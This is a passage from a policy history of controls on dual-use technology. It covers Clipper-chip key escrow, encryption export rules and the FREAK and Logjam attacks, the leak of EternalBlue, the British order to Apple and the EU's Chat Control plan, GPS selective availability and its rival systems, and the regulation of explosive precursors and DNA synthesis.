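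At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a new key for the conversation. The chip encrypted a copy of this key with its own permanent key and sent it in a short block of data with its serial number. Police with a warrant could record the call, read the serial number, collect the two halves of the chip's permanent key from the two agencies and decrypt the conversation.

The scheme depended on callers sending that block, so the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check. The check was only 16 bits long. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, reported in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that a random block would pass about once in 65,536 tries. At 38 thousandths of a second per try, his equipment needed about 42 minutes on average to find one. A user could then send the fake block and use the NSA's cipher with no usable spare key. That is too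 long to wait for a phone call, but a user could have prepared blocks in advance for some other uses. The chip's designers could probably have fixed the flaw with a longer check.

Finding buyers was a bigger problem. AT&T's Clipper device cost more than $1,000, and the government bought most of those sold. The Skipjack algorithm was classified, so outsiders could not check it for flaws. Foreign companies had little reason to buy a telephone whose key the American government held when they could buy one elsewhere.

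In a 1994 poll for *Time* and CNN, 80% of Americans opposed the Clipper chip after pollsters described it to them. The government had promised that using the chip would be voluntary, so criminals could choose other encryption. Documents that a privacy group later obtained show that the FBI and other agencies had privately concluded that escrow would work only if the law required it in all encryption products, which would have been much harder to win support for. Clipper was defunct by 1996, although the administration spent several more years trying to persuade companies to run escrow themselves.

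The commercial weakness was probably the most damaging of the three, because escrow cost buyers money without benefiting them. Companies keep spare keys to their own files in case an employee dies or leaves, but few have any use for a spare key to a finished telephone call. Public opposition might have faded if the chip had been cheap and popular.

### Treating code as a weapon

Meanwhile, people were publishing strong encryption without asking the government's permission. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let anyone with a home computer encrypt email. He worried about a Senate bill that urged companies to give the government access to the contents of messages, so he gave the program away before the bill could pass. Copies reached the internet and then other countries within days.

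Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, and the government did not stop foreigners from buying it. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The following year volunteers in Europe scanned several thousand printed pages of a newer version's source code, which gave them a legally exported copy.

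Officials had already treated paper and disk differently. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with working code printed in the back, but then ruled that a floppy disk with the same code was a munition. The distinction had some logic, since a disk saves a foreign buyer the typing, but typing in the code would have delayed a foreign government by perhaps a few days.

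Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the licensing system. He had written a small encryption program called Snuffle, and in 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials told him he would need a licence as an arms exporter. Bernstein sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeal court agreed by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence almost as they pleased, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court. The Commons had made much the same objection to book licensing in 1695.

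People often overestimate the ruling's importance. The court withdrew it that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeal court held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but neither court ruled out all restrictions on code. The question of when the government could restrict it came up again in the lawsuits over printable gun files.

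Commerce probably did more than the courts to end the limits. In June 1999 a George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 167 of them with strong ciphers. American companies argued that the rules were costing them sales without keeping encryption from anyone, and a majority of the House of Representatives had signed on to a bill to relax them. In 1996 the administration had offered one more deal, allowing companies to export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop spare-key systems, but this offered them little because DES was nearly worthless by then.

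In January 2000 the US government relented and let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. It also let anyone post open-source encryption code online if they notified the government. Export controls on encryption still exist, but they no longer keep strong ciphers from ordinary foreign customers.

The limits had nevertheless given intelligence agencies some time. Strong encryption was legal to export from 2000, but most people did not use it because their software did not encrypt data by default. At the start of 2016, only about 40% of the pages that Firefox users opened arrived over an encrypted connection. Leaks by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 sped up the move to default encryption. Apple started encrypting iPhones by default in 2014, and WhatsApp finished encrypting its users' messages in 2016.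 Strong encryption had taken about 40 years to get from a published paper to the phones of a billion people.

### What weak exports cost in 2015

Web servers kept support for export-grade encryption after the 40-bit browsers disappeared, in case someone connected with an old foreign browser. Few administrators remembered to switch it off.

The export rules had also limited RSA keys to 512 bits. RSA needs much longer keys than an ordinary cipher, because an attacker can break it by factoring a number, which is far quicker than trying every key. In 1999 a team with hundreds of computers needed several months to factor a 512-bit number. By 2015 factoring one took about seven hours on rented computers and cost around $100.

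In March 2015 a group mostly from the French institute INRIA and Microsoft Research announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker on the network between a browser and a website could change the browser's request for a secure connection into a request for export-grade encryption. The server would reply with a 512-bit key, which many browsers, including those on iPhones and Android phones, accepted because of a bug. The attacker could then factor the key and read or alter the traffic. Servers often kept the same weak key for days or longer, so factoring it once could expose many victims. When the attack was announced, about 37% of websites with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable. The NSA's public website also offered the weak keys.

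Two months later, David Adrian and colleagues described a second attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It worked similarly against the Diffie-Hellman method but needed no bug in the browser, because the flaw was in the rules for setting up secure connections. About 8% of the million most popular sites were vulnerable. Most of these used the same 512-bit prime number, which plays the role of 23 in the toy example. After a week of calculation on that prime, the team could break an individual connection in about a minute.

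Nobody has documented a large theft through either flaw, although a careful eavesdropper would leave few traces. The known costs are mostly for repairs. The rules were meant to weaken the security of foreigners, but by 2015, fifteen years after they ended, they were endangering Americans as well, because everyone's browsers and servers had to be able to communicate with each other.

### What police did instead

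After 2000, police could still gather evidence on people who used encryption. Encryption hides what people say, but often not who contacted whom, when and from where. This *metadata* is easy to store and search, and it can place a suspect at the scene of a crime. *Don't Panic* (2016), by a group convened by Harvard's Berkman Center, argued that metadata and the growing number of connected devices would make up for much of what encryption hid. But metadata may not show what someone was planning.

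Police can also read an encrypted message on the sender's or recipient's device, where it has to be readable. After a gunman and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI got a court order for Apple to write software that would help unlock the man's iPhone. Apple refused. The FBI withdrew the demand in March 2016 because it had bought a way in from an outside company, for about $900,000 according to one senator. Such tools soon became much cheaper. In *Mass Extraction* (2020), the research group Upturn found that at least 2,000 American law enforcement agencies had tools for searching phones, and that many used them for minor offences such as shoplifting.

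Investigators have also attacked the services that criminals prefer. French police put surveillance software on phones connected to EncroChat, an encrypted network popular with drug gangs, and by 2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests. The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone company, Anom, which distributed about 12,000 devices. These operations are good evidence that police can catch well-equipped criminals without weakening everyone's encryption, though they take years of work and help less in an ordinary case with one locked phone.

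### A stockpile that leaked

Breaking into a device usually requires a flaw that its maker does not know about. A government that finds one can report it, which protects everyone, or keep it secret for its own use. Keeping it secret is a form of central control that works only as long as nobody else finds or steals the flaw.

The NSA's EternalBlue tool exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker run programs on a remote computer without the owner clicking on anything. According to *The Washington Post*, the agency used it for more than five years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue the following month.

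On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, encrypting files and demanding payment to unlock them. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, halted it that day by registering a web address that the program checked before it attacked. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June a Russian attack on Ukraine, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue and spread around the world. The White House later put the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion.

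Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, so victims who had not installed it share the blame. The NSA has also said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it puts through review, but that figure does not show how dangerous the undisclosed flaws are. The agency reported the flaw that WannaCry used only after losing control of it.

Even a perfectly guarded stockpile loses its exclusivity as other people find the same flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of them in a year. At that rate, the chance that a flaw is discovered within five years is about 25% (1 − 0.943^5). Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using different data that year, put the yearly rate at 15% or more, which would raise the five-year chance to over half. The case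 for keeping a flaw secret is therefore much stronger for a few months than for five years.

### The police case for access and the engineers' reply

Police say that these workarounds are slow, expensive and unreliable, and that a court order should be enough. A British government spokesperson said that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that the same should apply online (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The government also argues that elected governments and independent judges should decide such matters, rather than technology companies.

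This is a serious argument, especially where children are concerned. Companies that can read messages find and report a great deal of child abuse material. Reports to the American clearing house for such material fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, after Meta began to encrypt Facebook Messenger by default. A new way of bundling duplicate reports explains only part of the fall.

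The police have sometimes overstated how much encryption hinders them. For months in 2017 and 2018, the FBI said that encryption had kept it out of nearly 7,800 phones in a year. It then admitted to counting many phones more than once, and press reports estimated the true number at between 1,000 and 2,000.

Security engineers mostly accept that police have legitimate needs, but they object that nobody knows how to build access to encrypted messages that only the police can use. Harold Abelson and 14 colleagues set out this objection in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). Modern messaging apps delete each key soon after use, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Police access would require keys that last, which a thief could steal and use to read old messages. It would also make systems more complex and lead to more mistakes, like the one the NSA made in Clipper. Once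 a company can open messages for one government, others will demand the same, including governments that jail journalists.

Real break-ins support the engineers' warnings about built-in access. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024, American officials confirmed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and copied information connected to court-ordered surveillance. American cybersecurity officials then advised people at risk to use end-to-end encrypted apps, in which only the sender and receiver hold the keys.

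Supporters of access can reply that companies already guard some dangerous secrets. Apple and Microsoft hold the keys that prove a software update is genuine, and a thief who stole them could take over a vast number of devices. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed that phone makers guard unlocking keys in the same way. Police would need to physically have the phone, and unlocking it would permanently disable it, so they could not unlock phones secretly or in bulk. Critics answered that a company uses its update keys rarely and under tight control, whereas thousands of police forces would send unlocking requests every day, some of them forged. The critics are probably right that guarding unlocking keys is riskier, but Ozzie's plan would be far less dangerous than a way into live messages, because a remote thief could do much less with a stolen key.

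### The British order to Apple

Britain has taken the most direct approach. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets the government issue a *technical capability notice*, a secret order requiring a company to keep or create the ability to help with investigations. In early 2025 the government served one on Apple over Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts most of what a customer stores on iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The keys exist only on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot decrypt the files even if a court orders it to.

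Apple withdrew the feature from British customers in February 2025, so it can again open their files in response to a warrant. The Record reported that Apple also said "we have never built a backdoor or master key" to any product.

The first order sought access to the data of iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to a court filing cited in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. American leaders objected strongly, and President Trump compared the demand to something China would do. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain dropped the demand in 2025 under American pressure, then made a narrower one that covered only British users. Apple is fighting this too. In August 2026 Liberty (2026), a British civil rights group, said that the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears such cases,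 had notified it of a second complaint from Apple.

For almost two years the government refused to confirm that any notice existed. It also tried to hide who the two sides were in Apple's first case, arguing that revealing "the bare details", as the judges, Singh and Johnson, called them, would damage national security. The judges rejected this argument in April 2025. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, quotes the judges' remark that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew.

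The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and will probably do so in the first half of 2027. The text of the notice is still secret. Britain has removed the feature from its own market, but customers in other countries, including France, could still turn it on in late November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

As Martin notes, two GCHQ officials argued in 2018 that criminals would not change services once they learned of an access scheme. That is plausible for the many criminals who are careless. More careful ones can encrypt their files with free software before uploading them, which the notice to Apple does not prevent.

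### The European plan to scan messages

The European Union has been arguing since 2022 over "Chat Control", its opponents' name for a law against online child sexual abuse. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, originally wanted to let authorities order the scanning of private messages, including encrypted ones. An app could do this by *client-side scanning*, which checks a picture or text on the user's own phone before the app encrypts it. The scanner can then see the content even though the encryption is unbroken. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson and other security researchers argued that this amounts to bulk interception carried out on everyone's phones.

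EU member states dropped the general duty to scan in November 2025, according to reporting quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025). The argument is now mostly about voluntary scanning by companies. Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that currently do this. In July 2026 the EU extended the temporary law that permits voluntary scanning, and Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt.

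Negotiators have not agreed on a permanent law. A sixth round of talks failed over private chats at the end of September, as Rudl reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). The European Parliament wants scanning only of particular suspects, with a judge's approval, and only for images the authorities have already identified. At least nine member states want companies to be free to look also for new images and for adults grooming children, according to a leaked German cable described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reports that the member states have apparently considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators.

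Scanning for new abusive material raises more false alarms than scanning for known material, because software can match a known image very reliably but can only estimate whether a new picture or conversation is abusive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company scans a billion messages a day, of which 1,000 are abusive. If the software catches all 1,000 but wrongly flags one innocent message in 10,000, it raises about 100,000 false alarms a day, and only about 1% of the flagged messages are abusive. Someone has to review the innocent ones too, which may include family photographs and teenagers' messages to each other.

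In June the negotiators provisionally agreed to leave end-to-end encrypted messages out of the permanent law. That agreement is now in doubt. According to Reuter, a document leaked on 1 December shows that Ireland, which is chairing the talks for the member states, proposed dropping the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers have signed an open letter against scanning everyone's messages without suspicion.

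The next round of talks is due on 8 December 2026. If it fails, the temporary law, which exempts encrypted messages, will stay in force until 3 April 2028.

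## Satellite navigation: a degraded public signal

In the 1990s the United States kept strong ciphers for its own citizens and exported weakened ones. It treated satellite navigation similarly. The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites that broadcast the time. Anyone with a receiver could use it for free, but until May 2000 the civilian signal usually contained deliberate errors.

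A GPS receiver measures how long each satellite's signal takes to arrive and multiplies that time by the speed of light to get a distance. It can work out where it is from its distances to four satellites. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so even a tiny error in a satellite's clock can make the calculated position wrong by metres.

### One system at two qualities

Each satellite sent a precise, encrypted code for American and allied forces and a coarser one for everybody else. The designers expected the civilian code to be accurate to about 100 metres and the military one to about 10, but early tests showed a much smaller gap. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), American military chiefs recommended in the late 1970s limiting civilian accuracy to 300–500 metres. The Defense Department first set the limit at 500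 metres, then relaxed it to 100 in 1983.

The Defense Department made the public signal less accurate by varying the satellites' clocks and broadcasting slightly false information about their orbits. It called this *selective availability* and began it on 25 March 1990. Military receivers held keys that let them remove the errors.

The council's figures show how much of the inaccuracy was deliberate. Selective availability typically added an error of 24 metres to the measured distance to a satellite, equivalent to a clock error of 80 billionths of a second. All the natural errors together, mostly from the upper atmosphere, came to about 8.1 metres. Independent errors combine through their squares:

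√(24² + 8.1²) ≈ 25.3 metres

The positions of the satellites in the sky roughly double the error, and doubling it again gives the distance within which about 95% of readings fall. For civilians, that distance was 4 × 25.3 metres, or about 101 metres. Without the deliberately added error, it would have been 4 × 8.1 metres, or about 32 metres.

| Signal, in 1995 | About 95% of readings fall within |
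|---|---|
| Military | 21 metres |
| Civilian, with deliberate errors | 100 metres |
| Civilian, without them (predicted) | about 30 metres |
| Civilian, with errors but also corrections from the ground | close to 1 metre in the best services |

In September 1990, six months after introducing the errors, the Defense Department switched them off for the Gulf War and left them off until the following July, according to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*. American forces did not have enough military receivers, so many of them relied on civilian ones. By switching off the errors, the department gave up the advantage in accuracy that it had wanted for such a war.

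### How corrections removed the errors

The last row of the table depends on *differential correction*. Suppose a station is fixed to a harbour wall at a precisely known position. From that position, it calculates that a satellite is 20,200,000 metres away, but the satellite's signal implies 20,200,030 metres. The station broadcasts a 30-metre correction for nearby receivers to subtract from their measured distance to that satellite. A ship in the bay receives the same satellite signal with almost the same error, so it subtracts the 30 metres, and it corrects its distance to every other satellite in view the same way.

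The station needs no secret key and doesn't have to separate the deliberate error from the rest. Its corrections also remove most of the natural error, so a fishing boat using them could determine its position more accurately than a warship using the military signal alone.

Selective availability made corrections go out of date quickly because the deliberate error kept changing. The National Research Council calculated that a station had to send a new correction about every 10 seconds to keep this part of the error below 20 centimetres, compared with every 22 minutes without the deliberate error. But a radio link can easily carry a short message every 10 seconds.

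By 1995 private companies were selling corrections across most of the populated world. The US Coast Guard, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Army Corps of Engineers were also planning correction services that would together cover the whole United States. One part of the government was paying to remove errors that another part was adding. Some of this spending would have been necessary anyway, because aircraft landing in fog need accuracy of about a metre and an immediate warning if a satellite fails.

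The Defense Department argued that an enemy was more likely to use the plain civilian signal, because it took less skill, and that American forces could jam or destroy correction stations in a war. The National Research Council's committee replied that anyone able to build a GPS-guided weapon could also set up a correction station in less than an hour, and that the station would be hard to find. The committee called selective availability "a strategy that will ultimately fail".

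The degraded signal was also good enough for many attacks. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study from the American research institute RAND, modelled an advanced missile with a range of 600 kilometres. Half of such missiles would land within 600 metres of the target without GPS, within about 215 metres with the degraded civilian signal, and within 160 metres with an undegraded one. The degraded signal therefore gave an attacker seven eighths of the possible improvement (385 of 440 metres). Selective availability made much difference only in narrower cases, such as when someone without corrections aimed a cruise missile at a small, strong building.

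### The decision of May 2000

By 1995, civilian users outnumbered military ones by about ten to one. Commercial users complained that correcting the errors cost them billions of dollars a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says*. Pace and colleagues doubted that accuracy mattered so much to the market, since falling prices were attracting far more buyers. They advised keeping selective availability until the military had demonstrated another way to stop an enemy from using GPS.

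The government more or less followed this advice. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) announced that the government intended to end selective availability within ten years, and told the Defense Department to develop measures that would counter hostile use without unduly disrupting civilians. The department completed its decisive test in early 2000. The satellites stopped adding errors just after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May.

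In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), President Clinton said the change would serve transport safety, science and commerce and, according to threat assessments, do minimal harm to national security. He also said the military could now deny GPS signals in a chosen region. At the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000), Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defence, said this ability was the only thing the government had been waiting for. Another official said foreign systems were "not really a driver".

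That denial is hard to accept in full. American officials had said in 1998 talks with Europe that they would consider ending selective availability if Europe adopted GPS as its standard. The National Research Council had also suggested in 1995 that ending it might forestall rival systems. The military test probably determined the date, but competition had given the government a reason to want the change.

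The improvement was immediate and required no new equipment. At a station in Erlanger, Kentucky, 95% of readings fell within 45.0 metres of the true position on 1 May and within 6.3 metres on 3 May, according to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* (2000). A rescuer with these readings would have had an area about 50 times smaller to search. But the station used better equipment than a hiker would carry. For ordinary users, officials predicted that accuracy would improve from 100 metres to 20.

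### Denying the signal in one region

Selective availability affected a taxi in Chicago as much as an enemy missile. Under the new policy, American forces would block the civilian signal only around a battlefield. Asked about a war in the Balkans, Money said that users in Berlin or Athens would have no problem. He would not explain the method, but the National Research Council had recommended *jamming*, which overwhelms a signal with radio noise, and *spoofing*, which broadcasts a false imitation of it.

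Jamming has a large advantage over degradation, because a correction station cannot repair a signal that receivers cannot pick up. Jamming can also block the corrections. In 1995, however, American military receivers first locked on to the civilian signal and used it to find the encrypted one, so jamming the civilian signal could hamper American troops too. The council therefore wanted receivers that could find the military signal directly.

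In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to add selective availability. That made its promise not to bring the errors back much more credible, since no later president could use those satellites to break it.

Regional denial works only if the enemy has no other satellite navigation signals to use, or if American forces can jam those as well. When Europe planned its own system, the United States objected that one of the proposed signals would overlap with a new American military signal, so jamming one would mean jamming both. Europe agreed in 2004 to use a different design.

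Anyone with a suitable transmitter can jam GPS signals, whereas only the owner of the satellites could switch selective availability on. In spring 2024 the airline Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month because interference, which Estonia blamed on Russia, prevented aircraft from using GPS to land there.

### Whether fear of denial created the rivals

Washington's ability to cut other powers off from GPS is commonly given as the reason they built their own systems, and it explains some cases better than others.

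Selective availability does not explain why Russia has its own system. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite of GLONASS, its military counterpart to GPS, in 1982, eight years before selective availability began. A country preparing for a possible war with the United States was unlikely to rely on American satellites anyway. GLONASS reached full strength in 1995 but then decayed, and by 2001 only about seven satellites were working. During that decline, Russia offered Europe joint ownership and management of a future system based on GLONASS. The Russian government began rebuilding GLONASS in 2001 and had a full set of satellites again in 2011. Its fear that the United States would deny it access to GPS had probably changed little over those years, but its oil income had grown greatly.

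Europe left a much fuller record of its reasons. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999), the founding proposal for the European system, warned that Europe's safety-critical navigation would depend on satellites outside its control, and that a monopolist might one day introduce charges. But much of the argument was industrial. The Commission expected a world market of €40 billion by 2005 and estimated that building the system would support 20,000 jobs.

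The Commission had first explored sharing GPS with the United States and accepted that developing a system jointly would probably be cheapest. But it wanted firm guarantees against disruption and a full part in controlling the system. American officials refused to share control, mainly for military reasons. If they had agreed, Europe might well have settled for a stake in GPS.

European governments also disagreed about what Galileo was for. Lembke's *The Politics of Galileo* (2001) describes France, Italy and Spain as the countries most concerned with strategic independence. One French official warned of remaining "under the yoke of an American monopoly" and cited the weaknesses that the Kosovo war had exposed in Europe's own systems. Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and Sweden stressed the commercial case and opposed military use, which they feared would put off investors. Fear of losing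 GPS in a war cannot have been the main reason these four countries supported Galileo.

Europe still wanted its own satellites after the United States ended selective availability, the deliberate errors in the public signal, in May 2000. *Galileo project set to continue*, a CORDIS report, quotes the Commission calling them "a prerequisite for the EU's independence" that November. This suggests that the errors had not been Europe's main complaint. The Americans had removed them but kept control of the system, and had just announced that they could deny the signal by region.

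The European Commission estimated in 1999 that Galileo would cost €2.2–2.9 billion, and by the end of 2000 the estimate had risen to €3.25 billion. Private investors were expected to pay a large share, but they hesitated to build a rival to a free service, and by 2007 the plan for a private operator had failed. European taxpayers took over the cost of building the system. By the time Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, the cost had reached around €10 billion, about what early critics had expected, according to European Voice. Governments kept paying without the private money, which suggests that they valued independence and support for their space industry more than direct profits.

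China's motives are harder to document. Its government approved the BeiDou system in 1994, launched the first two satellites in 2000 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020. Press reports put the cost at about $10 billion. A 2016 government white paper gives national security and economic and social development as reasons for the system, but only in general terms that don't show how much each mattered.

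In 2009 the *South China Morning Post* reported a more dramatic explanation for BeiDou from a retired Chinese officer, who said that two missiles China fired near Taiwan in March 1996 went astray because the United States had interfered with GPS. Nobody has confirmed this publicly. China had already approved BeiDou in 1994, so the incident, if it happened, could only have made the project more urgent. China also promised €200 million to Galileo in 2003, but Europe kept China out of the most sensitive parts of the project. Sharing in Galileo would have made China less dependent on the United States, but China would still have had to rely on Europe.

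Fear of losing access to GPS was probably a strong motive for the Chinese military and for France, but a weaker one for Europe as a whole, where industry and a say in running the system mattered at least as much. The deliberate errors mattered less, although a study ordered by Congress found in 1995 that they fed foreign distrust of GPS. A large power willing to spend some €10 billion could also afford navigation satellites, whereas most countries that lost access to American AI models in June 2026 could not build equivalents, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity*.

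### Which quality tiers lasted

Selective availability was in force for a little over nine years, not counting the break for the Gulf War. Even before it ended, users could easily evade it by applying corrections, and rival satellites would later have made it ineffective. New phones commonly use American, Russian, European and Chinese satellites together, so adding errors to GPS today would mostly drive users to the other three systems.

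Galileo's planners made a similar mistake when they counted on selling greater accuracy to paying customers. Companies were already selling corrections, and the EU eventually gave up on charging. Since January 2023 it has broadcast free corrections that let suitable receivers fix their position to within about 20 centimetres.

The encrypted military signals have survived because their main advantage is now resistance to jamming and spoofing. A ground station can measure the error in the public signal and broadcast corrections, but corrections cannot replace the secret key needed to use the military signals. Civilians cannot get that protection from another system either, because Europe, Russia and China also restrict their military-grade signals. A restriction on quality can last for decades under these conditions, but once users can restore the missing quality or get it elsewhere, it mainly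 burdens those who have not yet done so.

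## Explosives and synthetic DNA: controlling ingredients when knowledge is public

No government controls explosives or synthetic DNA the way the United States controlled GPS, whose signal it could degrade because it owned all the satellites. Chemists had published the principles of modern explosives by the middle of the nineteenth century, and anyone can look up the genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses in public databases. Governments have therefore asked or ordered the companies that sell the materials to monitor who buys them.

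### Dynamite and the British acts

Alfred Nobel, a Swedish chemist and manufacturer, patented dynamite in 1867. It was a much safer form of nitroglycerine, a liquid that had killed many of the people who made and transported it. Miners and railway builders wanted it at once. Nobel's companies sold 11 tonnes in 1867 and 3,120 tonnes in 1874. By then they had factories in more than a dozen countries.

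In 1869 Britain banned imports of nitroglycerine and anything that contained it, including dynamite, so Nobel's partners built a factory in Scotland. Parliament passed the Explosives Act in 1875, a year after a barge loaded with gunpowder blew up on a London canal. The act required licences for factories and large stores, limited how much a shop could keep and provided for inspections. It was a safety law. Buyers did not have to explain what the dynamite was for, and the usual penalty for making explosives illegally was a fine.

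In 1881 Irish republicans, many of them funded from the United States, began bombing British cities. A bomb damaged government offices in Whitehall in March 1883, and a few weeks later police found a secret nitroglycerine workshop in Birmingham. Parliament passed the Explosive Substances Act in about a day. Anyone who made or possessed explosives in suspicious circumstances now faced up to 14 years in prison unless they could show a lawful purpose. The act, which is still in force, also counted the materials for making an explosive as an explosive, so police could arrest a bomber who had only bought the ingredients.

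The bombings continued for almost two years. In February 1884 police found unexploded devices at London railway stations that contained American-made dynamite, which British licensing could not control. In January 1885 bombs went off at the Tower of London and in Parliament. The campaign then ended, probably more because of arrests, informers and quarrels among its sponsors than because of a shortage of dynamite.

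Anarchists on the Continent also found explosives easy to get. In 1892 the French anarchist Ravachol used dynamite stolen from a quarry, and the following year a bomb in a Barcelona opera house killed about 20 people. Germany tightened its own explosives laws in 1884, and France did the same in 1893. The United States mostly did not, and until 1970, except during the two world wars, an American farmer could buy dynamite at a hardware store with little federal interference. In 1927 Andrew Kehoe, the treasurer of a school board in Bath, Michigan, killed 38 children when he blew up the local school with explosives he had bought openly for farm work.

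### Whether open technology arms small groups

Dynamite is the first major case in Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory of how terrorists get their weapons. Cronin, an American scholar of terrorism, argues in *Power to the People* (2020) that small groups gain most from technologies that anyone can buy. She contrasts the "closed" military innovation of the twentieth century with today's "open" kind, in which companies develop drones, AI and synthetic biology and sell them to the public. In her account, terrorists seldom use the newest inventions and prefer things that are cheap, simple and easy to hide, and that have been on sale long enough to have many ordinary uses. A government that guards only its most secret laboratories would miss most of these technologies.

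The theory explains terrorists' choice of weapons better than the timing of their attacks. The timing of the dynamite bombings fits it well, since they began about 14 years after the patent, once dynamite was common in mines and quarries across Europe and America. But dynamite was still plentiful after 1885, and Irish republicans did not mount another bombing campaign in Britain until 1939.

Older weapons could also do as much harm as dynamite. In December 1867 Irish republicans used gunpowder to blow a hole in the wall of a London prison and killed 12 people, more than their entire dynamite campaign of the 1880s. Between 1894 and 1901 anarchists used blades and pistols to assassinate a French president, a Spanish prime minister, an Austrian empress, an Italian king and an American president.

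Cronin's two main historical cases, dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle, are both weapons that rebels and terrorists eagerly adopted. A proper test of the argument would look as closely at widely sold technologies that they ignored. The core of the argument still seems right. In the simple model of misuse, open sale raises N, the number of people who hold a tool. Politics has much more effect on p, the chance that any one of them misuses it, and p can fall a long way while N keeps growing.

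### Rules on bomb ingredients in Europe and America

Modern bombers often make their own explosives from chemicals with everyday uses in farming or cleaning. These chemicals are called *precursors*, and no government could ban them all.

The European Union's current rules, which took effect in February 2021, divide precursors into two groups. Private buyers may not have the more dangerous ones above a set concentration unless their country offers licences and grants them one. Business customers must prove who they are and what trade they are in. The second group stays on open sale. Sellers must report suspicious purchases from either group to the authorities within 24 hours, and they must also report large thefts and losses. The rules apply to online marketplaces as well as shops.

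The United States has no general equivalent for shop sales. It did have a programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, to stop terrorists from stealing chemicals or attacking the places that held them. Sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals had to report them and follow a security plan, and the government checked people with access against its terrorist watch list.

The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 in July 2023 to extend the programme for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). But an objection in the Senate blocked the bill just before the summer break, and the programme's legal authority expired on 28 July. England's licensing of the press also expired, in 1695, but only after the Commons had decided not to renew it.

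CISA, the agency in charge, can no longer inspect sites or require them to report their chemicals, according to its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023) reported that the watch-list checks stopped too. The programme apparently remains lapsed. According to the trade publication 3E, chemical industry leaders are pressing for its return, with support from police and both parties. Meanwhile, CISA offers companies voluntary advice.

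### How a supplier checks an order for DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA from chemicals and mails it. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook in New York used DNA made this way to build a working poliovirus without starting from a live virus. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, told *The New York Times* that the study was a warning about what terrorists could do.

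*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the checks that companies have developed since then. Software compares each order with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a human expert reviews the order. Many matches are harmless, partly because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives.

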